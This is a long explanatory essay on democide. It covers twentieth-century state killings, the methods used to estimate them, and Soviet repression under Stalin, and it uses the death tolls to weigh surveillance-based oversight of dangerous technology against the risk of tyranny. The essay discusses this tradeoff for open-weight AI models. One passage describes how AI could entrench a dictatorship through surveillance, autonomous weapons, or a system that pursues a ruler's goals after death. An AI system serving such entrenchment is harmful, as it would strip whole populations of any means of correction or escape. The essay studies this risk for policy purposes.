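# Democide: how many people totalitarian states killed in the twentieth century, and what that implies for AI-enabled tyranny

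## What democide means and why it matters for AI policy

Democide is the killing of unarmed people by a government. The political scientist R. J. Rummel explained the term in *Definition of Democide*, a chapter of his 1994 book *Death by Government*. He offered it as a counterpart to "murder" for killings by governments, because "genocide" left out many of the people whom twentieth-century states shot, starved or worked to death. The best-known cases are the Soviet Union under Stalin, Nazi Germany and the countries it occupied, China under Mao Zedong, and Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge. Historians have argued for decades over how many people these governments killed, and the numbers now also bear on the debate over who should control powerful artificial intelligence.

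That argument starts from the fear that a small group could kill a very large number of people, perhaps with an engineered pathogen. A central authority that watches how people use dangerous technology might stop such an attack, but a tyrant who captured the authority would inherit its powers. Spreading the technology widely gives a would-be tyrant capable rivals, but it also gives attackers better weapons.

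In AI policy, the choice is clearest with open weights. Weights are the numerical parameters that training produces, and a developer who releases them lets anyone run and alter the model. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* says these releases give startups, educators and governments tools they would otherwise lack, and let independent researchers test the systems directly. It also cites a warning from the International AI Safety Report that future releases will probably help even moderately skilled people with cyberattacks or biological experiments. Nobody can recall a released model. Others can retrain it to get around its safeguards, as the Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* points out, and the developer loses most of the controls it would have if people used the model through its own interface. The benefit to liberty is harder to establish. CSET, the Center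 for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, lists a more balanced distribution of power in the industry as a possible effect of open models, but treats it as a question for research.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), makes the best-known case for taking oversight seriously. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. If anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, some metal and a battery, physicists could not have kept the secret for long, and among millions of people a few would have used it. A real bomb takes several kilograms of fissile material, which is very hard to make, and Bostrom attributes our escape to luck.

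The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, and they have no reliable way to solve coordination problems among themselves. Human motives also vary so much that some people would wreck civilization even if they suffered greatly for it. "Devastation" means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP lasting over a decade. In a world of roughly eight billion people, 15 per cent is about 1.2 billion deaths. Bostrom notes that, as a share of population, this is more than double the combined toll of the First World War,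 the Spanish flu and the Second World War.

Bostrom considers defending against an easy weapon of this kind with preventive policing that no state has ever had. In his illustration, the "High-tech Panopticon", everybody wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones (the Orwellian name is deliberate). Software classifies the wearer's activity and sends suspicious footage to human officers, who can question the wearer or dispatch a drone or a police unit. If the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP. Some threats would also require strong global governance, since a pandemic could start in one state that declined to monitor its citizens and spread to all the others.

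The proposal is more troubling because warning of an attack could come only hours or days ahead, so the system would have to be built in advance and perhaps kept on standby. Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and concedes that building it carries a risk even if nobody intends to activate it. Technical safeguards might help, such as requiring several independent parties to consent before the system operates. Bostrom also suggests that a careful project begun in calm times could prevent a worse one begun in panic.

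Bostrom does not recommend this surveillance, and he declines to judge whether it would be worth having overall. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. A narrower option is for a few closely monitored companies to synthesize DNA as a service, so that nobody needs their own machine. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk* favours guarding the physical steps to a biological attack, partly because this concentrates less power than controlling the models does. Such measures ease the dilemma when an attack depends on a physical step that can be guarded, but they would do little against a weapon made from common materials such as glass and batteries.

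### Counting deaths on one side only

The costs of surveillance and global governance that Bostrom describes are political and cultural. Despots could protect themselves from rebellion, an intolerant majority could impose its views, people might become guarded and conventional, and a captured world government might end political progress for good. The paper doesn't estimate how many people such a government would kill. Bostrom acknowledges that it spends almost no time on the downsides, because they are already well known. Still, a reader who takes the comparison as it stands will weigh a billion deaths against a loss of freedom.

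A little algebra shows how much this matters. Let oversight lower the probability of an attack by *a* and raise the probability of a tyranny by *t*. If the attack would kill *A* people and the tyranny *T*, oversight saves lives on average when

*a* × *A* > *t* × *T*.

If *T* is zero, the inequality holds for any oversight that works at all, however much it raises the chance of tyranny. The only remaining argument against that oversight is the loss of freedom, and there is no agreed way to weigh freedom against lives.

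*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* estimates that open models able to give amateurs significant help with bioweapons might cause 100,000 deaths a year in expectation, with a lot of uncertainty. The essay still judges the benefits of releasing them to be larger, mostly because open models could reduce the later risk of losing control of AI. If openness also made a tyranny less likely, and that tyranny would kill 100 million people, each percentage point off its probability would save a million lives in expectation, as many as the attacks would take in ten years. The number of lives saved this way depends on how many people the tyranny would kill, and would be zero if it killed nobody.

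The comparison can also favor oversight. An attack at Bostrom's threshold would kill twelve times as many people as a tyranny with a toll of 100 million. Oversight that made the attack one percentage point less likely would therefore reduce expected deaths overall, unless it made the tyranny at least twelve points more likely. An attack that nobody prevented could also bring about the repression that opponents of oversight fear. In Bostrom's story of the easy bomb, the survivors of the first explosions live with informers, police raids and on-the-spot executions.

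### Caplan's reply

The economist Bryan Caplan had answered this line of thought eleven years earlier, in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Caplan asks why the totalitarian states of the twentieth century did not last. He locates their weak point in succession rather than revolt, since Communist rule was most secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions. New leaders came to power who would not keep sacrificing lives and wealth, largely because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime could shut out the world to keep its elite loyal, but it would then fall behind its rivals. A totalitarian world government would avoid this problem because it would have no rivals, and its elite would have no better example to see.

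Caplan thinks fear of catastrophe might bring about a world government. He argues that the risk of totalitarianism rises whenever a large movement believes that only great sacrifices can avert a grave danger to the world, so exaggerated warnings of doom could become the excuse for the worst outcome of all, a totalitarian world government. Such a government might also be poor at spotting the disasters it was created to prevent, because subordinates in totalitarian states are afraid to report bad news and leaders can ignore the warnings they do receive, as Stalin did when he had overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. Caplan grants, however, that totalitarian regimes can deal forcefully with the dangers they take seriously.

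The reply depends heavily on how likely the catastrophes are. Caplan accepts that if humanity is doomed without decisive action, a small probability of totalitarianism is the lesser evil, but he did not think humanity was doomed. After finishing the volume, he wrote on Econlib (2008) that nuclear war was the only threat in it that gave him pause, though it also covered AI and nanotechnology. Someone who thinks an engineered pandemic is likely will find the argument much less persuasive.

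Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and then last for at least a thousand years. His estimate was 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries did not decrease, and 25 per cent if only one remained. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a 2024 article by Stephen Clare for the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, puts the risk of stable totalitarianism at about 0.3 per cent over roughly the next century. It multiplies a 25 per cent chance that technology makes entrenchment possible, a 25 per cent chance that somebody tries, and a 5 per cent chance that they succeed. The two estimates cover different events and periods, and both are presented as rough. The article also gives weight to a route that Caplan thought highly implausible, in which one country gains a decisive lead in AI and uses it to dominate the rest.

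Caplan writes that totalitarian governments killed over 100 million civilians, and the 80,000 Hours article says that these regimes "killed over 100 million people" in less than a century. Elsewhere, the article gives a more cautious estimate of "tens of millions, and perhaps over 100 million" for a list of atrocities that includes Imperial Japan's war crimes. The 100 million figure needs testing country by country, and the result depends on which deaths count as killings.

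### What democide includes

Rummel's definition of democide covers cases in which officials, carrying out government policy or orders from the top, deliberately kill someone who has no weapon or has been disarmed. It applies regardless of the victim's nationality or the motive, whether people were killed for their race, religion, class or politics, because an official had a quota to fill, or because the state wanted their labour. Democracies can commit democide as well as dictatorships.

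More contentiously, Rummel treats deaths that a government causes through a reckless and depraved disregard for life as though it had intended them, much as a court may convict a mother who lets her baby starve. He therefore counts deaths from lethal conditions in camps and prisons and deaths during forced deportation. He also counts famine deaths if the authorities withheld aid or knowingly made the famine worse. His example is the Soviet prisoners who died of cold and thirst on the way to the labour camps. He calls their deaths democide even though the state lost their labour and did not want them to die.

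The definition excludes three kinds of killing by governments: executions for crimes that most countries regard as capital, such as murder or treason, provided that the government did not invent the charge; the killing of rioters holding weapons; and the killing of civilians during an attack whose primary target is military.

Battle deaths are thus separate from democide, though many wars include both. Rummel counts civilians killed in an attack on a munitions plant as war dead, but he counts those killed in the indiscriminate bombing of a city as victims of democide, including those killed in the American raids on Tokyo, Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Soldiers killed after they surrender can also be victims of democide. Comparisons of democide with war deaths can count people twice, because the usual totals for the Second World War include people whom the Nazis murdered.

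Democide differs from genocide, which the United Nations convention of 1948 defines as any of five kinds of act committed with intent to destroy, in whole or in part, a national, ethnic, racial or religious group. The definition leaves out political groups and social classes, so a state can shoot hundreds of thousands of people as class enemies without legally committing genocide. The convention also covers acts that kill nobody, such as preventing births within a group or transferring its children to another group, and these are not democide. Mass killing, which Rummel calls mass murder, usually means the indiscriminate killing of a large number of people. Democide has no minimum number of deaths, and it includes the secret execution of one carefully chosen dissident.

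### Totalitarian regimes and entrenched tyrannies

A totalitarian regime is a dictatorship that tries to control all of social life through one ideology, one party, surveillance and terror. Caplan uses a similar list from the historian Richard Pipes, which adds central command of the economy, and attributes every item to the rulers' aim of remaking people as their willing servants. Most dictators want only obedience. Caplan argues that totalitarian states needed only a small fraction of their brutality to stay in power and used the rest to change how people behaved. Totalitarianism is a matter of degree. Nazi Germany tried to control nearly every area of life only in the last years of the war, and China moved from totalitarian to merely authoritarian rule under Deng Xiaoping.

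An entrenched tyranny is a dictatorship that revolt, defeat or the death of its leader can no longer remove. Past regimes ended in roughly these ways, and 80,000 Hours describes how AI might prevent each of them. Autonomous weapons could counter foreign rivals, surveillance could counter resistance, and an AI system could keep pursuing the dictator's goals after the dictator dies. The tyrant need not be totalitarian, and Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration* considers small groups as well as authoritarian leaders. An entrenched tyranny also need not rule the whole world, since ruling one large country would be enough to trap hundreds of millions of people. It would not necessarily kill them. Caplan allows that drugs or genetic engineering might make a population so docile that its rulers would have little need for violence.

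### Three counts

Death tolls depend heavily on which deaths they include, so it helps to separate three totals. The narrow count includes only people a regime killed on purpose, by shooting, gas or starvation. The middle count adds deaths in camps, in prisons and during deportation. The broad count also adds deaths from famines that policy caused, where nobody has shown that the regime intended to kill.

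Democide in Rummel's sense covers most of the middle count and some famines, depending on what officials knew and whether they withheld help, so it matches none of the three counts exactly. Whether famine deaths are included makes a large difference to the total. Caplan's total of about 110 million deaths consists of 20 million for the Soviet Union, 25 million for Nazi Germany and 65 million for Maoist China. He attributes 30 million of the Chinese deaths to starvation in the Great Leap Forward, Mao's attempt at forced industrialization. Excluding those deaths alone reduces the total to 80 million, and the same question of what to include applies to the Soviet famine of the early 1930s.

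## How deaths caused by a state are counted

Because dictatorships do not publish running totals of the people they kill, historians estimate the numbers afterwards from the regime's files, censuses, death registers, survivors' accounts, graves and lists of names. Estimates from different sources have sometimes differed by a factor of ten. Even when historians agree on how many people died, they must still decide which deaths to attribute to the state.

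### The regime's own records

Secret police forces and camp administrations keep records of death sentences, transport lists and yearly counts of prisoners who arrived, died, escaped or were released. Historians can use these records to work out deaths by year and by type of victim.

The Soviet archives began to open in the late 1980s, which greatly changed the estimates. The historian Robert Conquest had estimated that 12 million people died in the labour camps between 1936 and 1950, assuming an average of eight million prisoners and a death rate of 10 per cent a year. *Victims of Stalinism and the Soviet Secret Police* (Wheatcroft 1999) cites archival figures of one to two million prisoners and a death rate of about 7 per cent, or roughly 1.6 million deaths. Most of the difference between the two totals comes from the number of prisoners.

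Conquest distrusted the new figures. Wheatcroft (1996), in *The Scale and Nature of German and Soviet Repression and Mass Killings*, replied that the summary reports for Soviet leaders agree with the extensive accounts from which officials compiled them. This agreement is a good reason to doubt forgery, but deaths that officials left out of the accounts would be missing from the summaries too.

In *Soviet Repression Statistics* (2002), the economist Michael Ellman describes several such gaps. Camps "freed" dying prisoners, which kept their deaths out of the statistics. The statistics also omit some killings entirely, including the shooting of 21,857 prisoners from Soviet-occupied Poland in 1940, and some series appear to contradict each other. Ellman therefore prefers a range to a single number. Taken literally, the police files give 834,000 deaths from repression in 1937 and 1938, but he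 thinks 950,000 to 1.2 million is more realistic. Wheatcroft also gives a range for the death rate in the camps. His minimum uses only recorded deaths, while his maximum also counts as dead every prisoner who vanished in transit or escaped and stayed free.

Records of killings are weakest where leaders did not want them kept. Wheatcroft points out that Stalin signed the papers and insisted on documentation, while Hitler took care to sign nothing about the murder of Jews and communists.

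### Censuses and death registers

A peasant who starves at home leaves no police file. To estimate deaths of this kind, demographers compare the number of people who died with the number who would have died in normal conditions:

excess deaths = observed deaths − (baseline mortality × population)

In an invented country of 100 million people, 20 in every 1,000 die in a normal year, so the baseline is 2 million deaths. If 30 in every 1,000 die during a famine year, the register shows 3 million deaths, and the excess is 1 million. The table shows how that excess changes under different assumptions.

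| Assumption | Expected deaths | Actual deaths | Excess deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline of 20 per 1,000, complete register | 2.00 million | 3.00 million | 1.00 million |
| Baseline of 17 per 1,000 | 1.70 million | 3.00 million | 1.30 million |
| Baseline of 23 per 1,000 | 2.30 million | 3.00 million | 0.70 million |
| A tenth of deaths unregistered in the famine year only | 2.00 million | 3.33 million | 1.33 million |
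| A tenth of deaths unregistered in normal years too | 2.22 million | 3.33 million | 1.11 million |

The number of excess deaths is a fairly small difference between two large numbers, so an error in either one causes a proportionally larger error in the result. Changing the baseline by 15 per cent changes the excess by 30 per cent.

No choice of baseline is neutral. *Demographic Consequences of the Great Leap Forward in China's Provinces* (Peng 1987) used the years just before the disaster. But China's recorded death rate had been falling fast, from 20 per 1,000 in 1949 to 10.8 in 1957. Had it gone on falling, a baseline fixed at the level of 1956 and 1957 would be too high and the estimate of excess deaths too low. A baseline taken from the years just after a famine is too low, because hunger has already killed many of the frail and the death rate dips below normal. Scholars still dispute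 the right baseline for China. One sensible response is to publish several estimates, as *Mortality among populations affected by armed conflict in northeast Nigeria* does with best-case and worst-case versions of what would have happened without the crisis.

Registers are also incomplete, especially when the officials who keep them are hungry or afraid. Peng cites an estimate that Chinese officials registered only about 64 per cent of deaths between 1958 and 1962. How much this matters depends on whether registration was equally poor beforehand, as the last two rows of the table show. If it got worse during the famine, a researcher who does not correct the register will understate the toll.

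When death records are unreliable, researchers can estimate deaths from two good censuses. The population at the second census equals the population at the first, plus births, minus deaths, plus net migration. If researchers know the other quantities, they can solve for deaths, including unrecorded ones.

In practice, every term in the census equation has to be corrected first. Rudnytskyi, Levchuk and colleagues (2015) did this for the Ukrainian famine of 1932–34 in *Demography of a man-made human catastrophe*. The 1926 census had missed about 6 per cent of children under five. The 1937 census showed so few people that the government declared it defective and shot or imprisoned its organizers, but it needed a correction of only 0.4 per cent. Officials then inflated the 1939 census, by 2.6 per cent in Ukraine. The team estimated unregistered infant deaths using ratios from Hungary, where infants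 died in a similar pattern and the records were better, and used those deaths to estimate missing births in normal years. They calculated unregistered rural deaths in the famine years as the remainder in the equation. They also had to add about 145,000 people executed in Ukraine in 1937 and 1938, whose deaths had never been entered in the ordinary registers. They estimate that the famine caused 3.9 million excess deaths.

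Migration is the weak point in this procedure, because it cannot distinguish unrecorded emigrants from people who died. Another team of demographers, Meslé and colleagues, put the Ukrainian toll at 2.6 million. *How much schizophrenia do famines cause?* attributes the gap between the two estimates largely to their assumptions about emigration.

Reconstruction is better for ruling out totals. Both Ukrainian estimates are too low to be consistent with the seven to ten million deaths that the former president Viktor Yushchenko has claimed. Harrison (2017) likewise checked a claim that the Soviet Union lost 42 million people in the Second World War against the country's demographic accounts and found it "without foundation", so the older figure of 26 to 27 million still stands.

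### Lost births

A famine also reduces the population by lowering births. Hungry women conceive less often, and couples separate or delay marriage, so a later census counts fewer children than demographers expected. Children who were never born are lost births and don't belong in a death toll, but babies who were born and then starved do.

Peng estimates that China had about 25 million births "lost or postponed" between 1958 and 1962. Births per woman up to age 39 fell from about 5.6 before the Great Leap Forward to 3.06 in 1961, then jumped to 6.9 in 1963 as some of the postponed births took place. This rebound reduced the shortfall from slightly more than one normal year's births to about nine-tenths of a year's.

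Phrases such as "population loss" and "demographic losses" often cover both deaths and lost births. Rudnytskyi and colleagues estimate Ukraine's losses at 4.5 million, made up of 3.9 million deaths and 0.6 million lost births. A headline of "4.5 million killed" would wrongly include 600,000 people who were never born. The same mistake would be much larger for China, where Li (2017) puts excess deaths at between 16.5 and 30 million, and births that were lost or delayed at between 30 and 33 million. Adding the two would at least double the death toll.

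An estimate of excess deaths also depends on how many births a demographer assumes. If more babies were born between two censuses, more people must have died to leave the same number of survivors. Conquest's estimate of perhaps 16 to 18 million excess deaths in the Soviet Union between 1926 and 1939 fits the censuses only if one assumes more births and makes a large cut to the 1939 total. Ellman reports that most specialists find these adjustments implausible, and that the demographic data point to about 10 million.

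### Surveys and testimony

Where there are no usable registers, researchers can ask a sample of surviving families which of their relatives died, then apply the sample's death rate to the whole population. Cetorelli, Sasson and colleagues (2017), in *Mortality and kidnapping estimates for the Yazidi population*, interviewed a random sample of 1,300 displaced households in Iraqi Kurdistan about relatives whom the Islamic State had killed or kidnapped the year before the interviews. Researchers have also used surveys in Cambodia. Surveys miss families in which everyone died, and they can count a death twice if two surviving branches of a family both report it.

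Multiplying an excess death rate by a whole population also multiplies any error in the baseline. *Users' guides to the medical literature* describes a survey in the Democratic Republic of Congo that found 2.1 deaths per 1,000 people a month, against an assumed baseline of 1.5. The extra 0.6, over 16 months and 63.7 million people, comes to about 607,000 deaths. A baseline of 1.8 would have halved the toll. The guide prints these rates as daily, but only monthly rates produce its total, since daily rates would imply more than 18 million deaths.

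Memoirs and witness statements are excellent evidence of what happened in a camp but poor evidence of the numbers involved. Conquest's estimate of three million deaths in Kolyma, a group of camps in the Soviet far north-east, looked cautious but was far too high. He calculated that five main ships, each carrying about 4,000 prisoners and making ten or eleven trips a year, could have delivered over 200,000 people annually, which was the most they could have carried if they did nothing else. He then applied death rates of 20 to 35 per cent a year. Russian historians with access to the local archives found 175,000 to 250,000 deaths among 700,000 to 750,000 prisoners, which means that the share Conquest assumed died each year was close to the share who died over the whole life of the camps.

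Such errors can make an estimate too high or too low. Eugen Kogon, a former inmate of Buchenwald, wrote one of the first surveys of the Nazi camps when people believed that 3.5 to 4.5 million had died at Auschwitz. Historians now put the figure between 1.1 and 1.5 million. Kogon also left out at least 700,000 people shot by mobile killing squads, but his total of 7.1 million is still of the right order of magnitude. Conquest's estimate of about a million executions in 1937 and 1938, drawn largely from memoirs, was much closer to the archival figure than Wheatcroft and other critics had expected.

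Testimony also depends on who survived to write and who found readers. Ellman notes that most accounts of the Soviet camps come from political prisoners, although in most years the authorities classed the majority of inmates as criminals. The Kazakh nomads and Russian peasants who starved left far fewer books.

### Graves and lists of names

Graves can prove a killing that a government denies. During the Second World War, the Germans opened mass graves at Katyn and Vinnytsia that held victims of the Soviet secret police. The Katyn victims are among the 21,857 people left out of the police statistics. Graves are a much weaker basis for a national total. The bodies found set a minimum, and any higher estimate requires guessing how many graves remain undiscovered and how many bodies they hold. Bones alone also don't show who did the killing, and the Soviet government blamed the Germans for Katyn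 for decades.

Researchers can compare two separate lists of named victims to estimate how many people appear on neither. *Quantifying underreporting of law-enforcement-related deaths in United States vital statistics* does this for deaths caused by American police in 2015. A media database, The Counted, had 1,086 names and the official statistics had 523, with 487 people on both. The Counted therefore included 93 per cent of the officially recorded deaths. If it included the same share of all deaths, the true number was about 1,166, and the official statistics omitted more than half.

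The calculation assumes that being on one list makes a person no more likely to be on the other. This is doubtful in a dictatorship, because secret killings in remote districts tend to be missing from every list, which makes the estimate too low. In the American case, allowing for a strong link between the lists raised the total only to 1,233, but those lists already included nearly everybody. A third list helps. *Deaths, injuries and detentions during civil demonstrations in Sudan* matched three lists by name, date and place to estimate how many protesters the security forces had killed. The technique suits recent killings whose victims somebody named, but it can do little for a famine whose victims nobody listed.

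### Murder, manslaughter and judgement

Deciding who was to blame for the deaths often changes a total more than any of these measurement problems. The two reconstructions of the Ukrainian famine differ by 1.3 million deaths, but leaving the famine out of Stalin's toll lowers it by at least 2.6 million.

Wheatcroft uses a distinction similar to the one between murder and manslaughter in criminal law. He separates people a state kills by conscious action from people who die after it puts them where they are likely to die of hunger, disease or exhaustion. He attributes to Stalin's regime in the 1930s and 1940s about one million deliberate killings, and about two million deaths from criminal neglect among people in camps, exile and other captivity. He holds Hitler responsible for the murder of at least five million people. Adding deaths from neglect, especially from famine, can put Stalin ahead,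 so part of the disagreement over which dictator killed more is about which deaths to count.

The line between murder and manslaughter is sometimes hard to draw. About three million of the 5.3 million Soviet soldiers whom the Germans captured died. Wheatcroft lists them under deaths in detention, but admits that this is "rather arbitrary" because the Germans did very little to keep them alive, and later says that the deaths were arguably purposive. Classifying them that way would move three million deaths from manslaughter to murder. Labour camps pose the same difficulty on a smaller scale, because a guard can kill a prisoner by cutting rations as well as by shooting.

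Famine deaths are even harder to classify. Wheatcroft blames the Soviet famine on criminal neglect but leaves it out of his count of mass killing, because he found no evidence that the regime meant people to die. Rudnytskyi and colleagues take the opposite view of the famine in Ukraine. They point out that from late 1932 the authorities seized all food, not only grain, closed the republic's borders to peasants looking for food, and sealed off some villages completely. Ellman thinks it possible but unproven that Stalin wanted large numbers of Ukrainians to die, and more likely that he did not care. He adds that if Stalin was badly informed about the harvest, that may not excuse him, because his terror made it dangerous to bring him bad news.

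Ellman concludes that estimates of the "victims of Stalinism" would differ even if the statistics were perfect, because deciding which deaths to include is a matter of judgement. He separates famine victims from victims of repression, partly because other governments also let millions starve, as the British did in Bengal in 1943. This makes sense for isolating what was peculiar to Stalin, but it is a weaker reason to leave out famine when counting how many people a form of government kills. To be consistent, anyone who includes Soviet famine deaths in that count would have to judge Bengal by the same test.

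### Assigning each death to a count

The narrow count includes only deaths for which there is good evidence that officials meant the victim to die. Without that evidence, a death goes in the middle count if the victim died in custody, in exile or on the way to either, and in the broad count if the victim starved elsewhere in a famine that government policy caused or made much worse. If historians disagree about intent, the death stays in the wider count, so the narrow count is a minimum.

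The middle count includes everyone who died in custody, because that is what the records list, including some people who would have died anyway. The overstatement is modest for the Soviet camps. Prisoners there normally died at four or five times the rate of civilians of the same age and sex, so between a fifth and a quarter of the deaths would have occurred in freedom. The overstatement is larger for places of exile, where mortality had fallen to normal levels by 1937. For famines, the broad count includes only deaths above the baseline.

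None of the three counts includes battle deaths or lost births, or subtracts what Ellman calls "excess lives", the people who survived because ordinary death rates fell under the same regime. Ellman considers it a matter of judgement whether to set these against the dead, but saving some people through vaccination does not undo the shooting of others. Published totals seldom follow one rule throughout. Rummel's totals average other writers' estimates, so they carry over the definitions those writers used.

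## The Soviet Union under Stalin

Joseph Stalin ruled the Soviet Union from the late 1920s until he died in 1953, and the mass killing ended with his death. His police shot about a million people. Roughly three million more died in camps or in exile, and over five million starved in the famine of the early 1930s. Historians now agree fairly closely on how many people were shot. They are less sure how many prisoners died, and they still disagree about whether Stalin intended the famine to kill people.

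### Order 00447

Most of the shootings took place in 1937 and 1938, during what historians call the Great Terror. Stalin expected a war and wanted to remove anyone who might side with an invader. He was especially suspicious of former kulaks, the better-off peasants whom the state had dispossessed and deported a few years earlier. Many had since escaped or served out their terms, and a new constitution had just given them the vote.

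In *The Great Terror*, Jansen and Petrov (2002) trace the plan's numbers to 2 July 1937, when Stalin instructed regional party and police chiefs to register the kulaks and criminals who had returned home. The chiefs had five days to report how many people they proposed to shoot and how many to imprison. Nikita Khrushchev, who then ran the party in Moscow, reported 41,305 people, 8,500 of them for shooting. Gregory's chapter, also called *The Great Terror*, explains that local offices could work this fast because the police already had card files on people with criminal records, people without political rights and expelled party members.

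On 30 July Nikolai Yezhov, the head of the security police (the NKVD), issued Order No. 00447. It divided victims into those the police would shoot and those they would send to camps or prisons for eight to ten years. Each of 64 republics and provinces received a quota for each category, and the camps had to shoot 10,000 of their own prisoners. In all, the order called for 75,950 executions and 193,000 prison or camp sentences within four months.

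In each district an "operational group" of police officers collected evidence, drew up an arrest list, made the arrests and extracted confessions, routinely by torture. It then sent a short file to a troika, a panel normally made up of the regional police chief, the party secretary and the prosecutor. The accused did not attend and could not appeal. If the troika chose death, the same operational group shot the accused in secret. The Leningrad troika condemned 658 people on 9 October 1937, and an officer from Tyumen in Siberia later testified that he sometimes presented 50 or 60 people's cases in an hour.

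Regional chiefs could shoot fewer people than their quota, but they needed Yezhov's permission to shoot more (Orton, 2023, *NKVD Order No. 00447 (English Translation)*). In practice, nearly all the pressure was to shoot more. Moscow had arrested several regional police chiefs that July. Yezhov told a new chief in Smolensk "better too far than not far enough", and officers in Western Siberia were ecstatic to hear that their province had come second in the country for liquidating enemies.

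Regions reported their results every five days and kept asking for larger quotas. Western Siberia had permission to shoot 5,000 people, and by early October its troika had sentenced almost 14,000 to death. Omsk started with a quota of 1,000. On 10 December its police chief reported 11,050 death sentences and asked Yezhov to approve the last 50, which suggests that Moscow had already agreed to the other 11,000. At the end of January 1938 the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, gave some regions new quotas and told the others to close their troikas by 15 February (Bukovsky Archive, 2017). Four days after that decision, Stalin received a telegram from Gorky (*Great Terror in Gorky Region*, Bukovsky Archive, 2016). The troika there had sentenced 9,600 people within its quota, and the regional party committee wanted to shoot another 3,000 and imprison another 2,000.

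Local officials had some influence on the Terror, but requests like these do not show that they were out of control. *Regional influences on the formulation and implementation of NKVD Order 00447* (2010) finds that regional leaders affected the choice of targets, the first quotas and the extension of the deadline, but describes their role as subordinate. Jansen and Petrov likewise find that most regions kept strictly to quotas that Moscow had approved, and they think Stalin personally authorized the increases. By November 1938 the troikas had sentenced 767,397 people under the order, 386,798 of them to death, which was five times the original quota for executions.

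### The death toll of 1937–38

Alongside Order 00447, the NKVD ran "national operations" against Poles, Germans, Latvians, Finns and other minorities with ties to countries that Stalin feared. These operations had no quotas, so regional officials could arrest as many people as they liked. They sent albums of short case summaries to Moscow, where officials often went through 600 to 2,000 cases in an evening. The Polish operation led to almost 144,000 arrests and more than 111,000 death sentences. The national operations together led to 247,157 death sentences.

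The kulak and national operations account for about 93 per cent of the death sentences the NKVD recorded in these two years. The show trials of famous Bolsheviks are much better known, but fewer than one in ten of the people arrested were party members (not counting those already expelled). Most victims were peasants, workers, priests, petty criminals or people with foreign surnames.

The recorded total is 681,692 death sentences, with 353,074 in 1937 and 328,618 in 1938. The historian Timothy Snyder (2011), in The New York Review of Books, gives 682,691, which looks like the same figure with two digits swapped. Gregory attributes all of these shootings to Order 00447, but the order accounts for only 57 per cent of them.

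More people died than the records show. In Turkmenistan officials shot about 25 per cent more than Moscow had authorized, and prisoners also died under interrogation and in the camps. Ellman allows for this in his estimate of 950,000 to 1.2 million repression deaths in these two years. For the upper figure he assumes 850,000 killings by the police, 200,000 deaths in detention and 5,000 additional executions of ordinary criminals. He also assumes that a quarter of the 644,000 prisoners released from the camps died soon afterwards from their treatment. This last assumption is the weakest, since nobody had counted those deaths when he wrote. Without it his upper figure would be a little over a million.

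### Camps and deportation

Ellman estimates that political repression killed 3 to 3.5 million Soviet citizens from 1921 onwards. About a million were shot, 1 to 1.5 million died as deportees, and perhaps a million died as prisoners.

The state deported about six million people, usually whole families, to remote parts of the country. It began with 1.8 million kulaks in 1930 and 1931. Later deportations mostly targeted ethnic minorities. *The scale of Soviet political terror*, which Zhemkova wrote for Memorial, the Russian organization that documents Soviet repression, lists more than forty deportation campaigns. They include the deportation of 927,000 Soviet Germans and Finns in 1941 and of 484,000 Chechens and Ingush in 1944. Deportees died because the state sent them to places where it had not provided enough food or shelter. About 27,000, or 17 per cent, of the Crimean Tatars sent to Uzbekistan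 in 1944 were dead by the end of 1945.

Officials recorded 390,000 deaths among deportees between 1932 and 1940, and about half a million more died between 1940 and 1952. The rest of Ellman's estimate has to cover people who died on the way or before proper records began. These deaths are hard to count because officials opened a deportee's file only on arrival. By the start of 1932, 490,000 of the deported kulaks had disappeared from the settlements, and Ellman thinks most of them had run away.

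Ellman deliberately counted only political prisoners, so the figure for prisoners understates total deaths in the Gulag, the system of labour camps and colonies. The Gulag's registers show 1.6 to 1.7 million deaths between 1930 and 1956, and political prisoners made up about a fifth of the people sent there. About a third of a million of them died if their death rate was the same as other prisoners', or two-thirds of a million if it was twice as high. Ellman rounds this up to "perhaps one million" to allow for unrecorded deaths and for political prisoners whom the authorities had classed as criminals.

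The middle count includes all prisoners who died, not only political ones, so it uses the full 1.6 to 1.7 million. Adding the shootings and the deportees brings the total to about 3.6 to 4.2 million deaths. The extra prisoners include murderers and thieves, but also people like the factory worker who, according to *Victims of Stalinism* (Conquest, 1997), got five years for twice being more than ten minutes late for work.

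About 30 per cent of registered Gulag deaths occurred from 1941 to 1943, when the German invasion had cut off much of the country's food. Snyder asks whether these 516,543 people were victims of Stalin, of Hitler or of both. Both men seem to be to blame, but a count by custody includes these deaths in the Soviet total, because Stalin's government held the prisoners and decided who would eat.

### Prisoners released to die

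Camp directors had production plans to meet, and prisoners too starved to work still had to be fed and guarded. From 1930 police orders let directors discharge the old and the very ill, whom one order called "unfit for work ballast". In 1942 the authorities approved a list of incurable conditions that qualified a prisoner for release, two of which were bureaucratic terms for starvation. An instruction of April 1943 forbade camps to include the deaths of released prisoners in their statistics. Discharging a dying prisoner therefore raised a camp's output per prisoner and lowered its recorded death rate. Ellman describes a woman who was told in 1942 that a Siberian camp had released her father and she should collect him. The journey took her two months, and he was dead by the time she arrived.

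The historian Golfo Alexopoulos argued in *Illness and Inhumanity in Stalin's Gulag* (2017) that six million people died in the Gulag, and that its deadliest period was the last years of Stalin's life, not the war. According to a 2018 review in *Slavic Review*, the book has no detailed breakdown of the six million and relies mainly on indirect or misinterpreted evidence. The reviewer adds that no newly discovered document proves that Stalin deliberately organized mass starvation in the camps.

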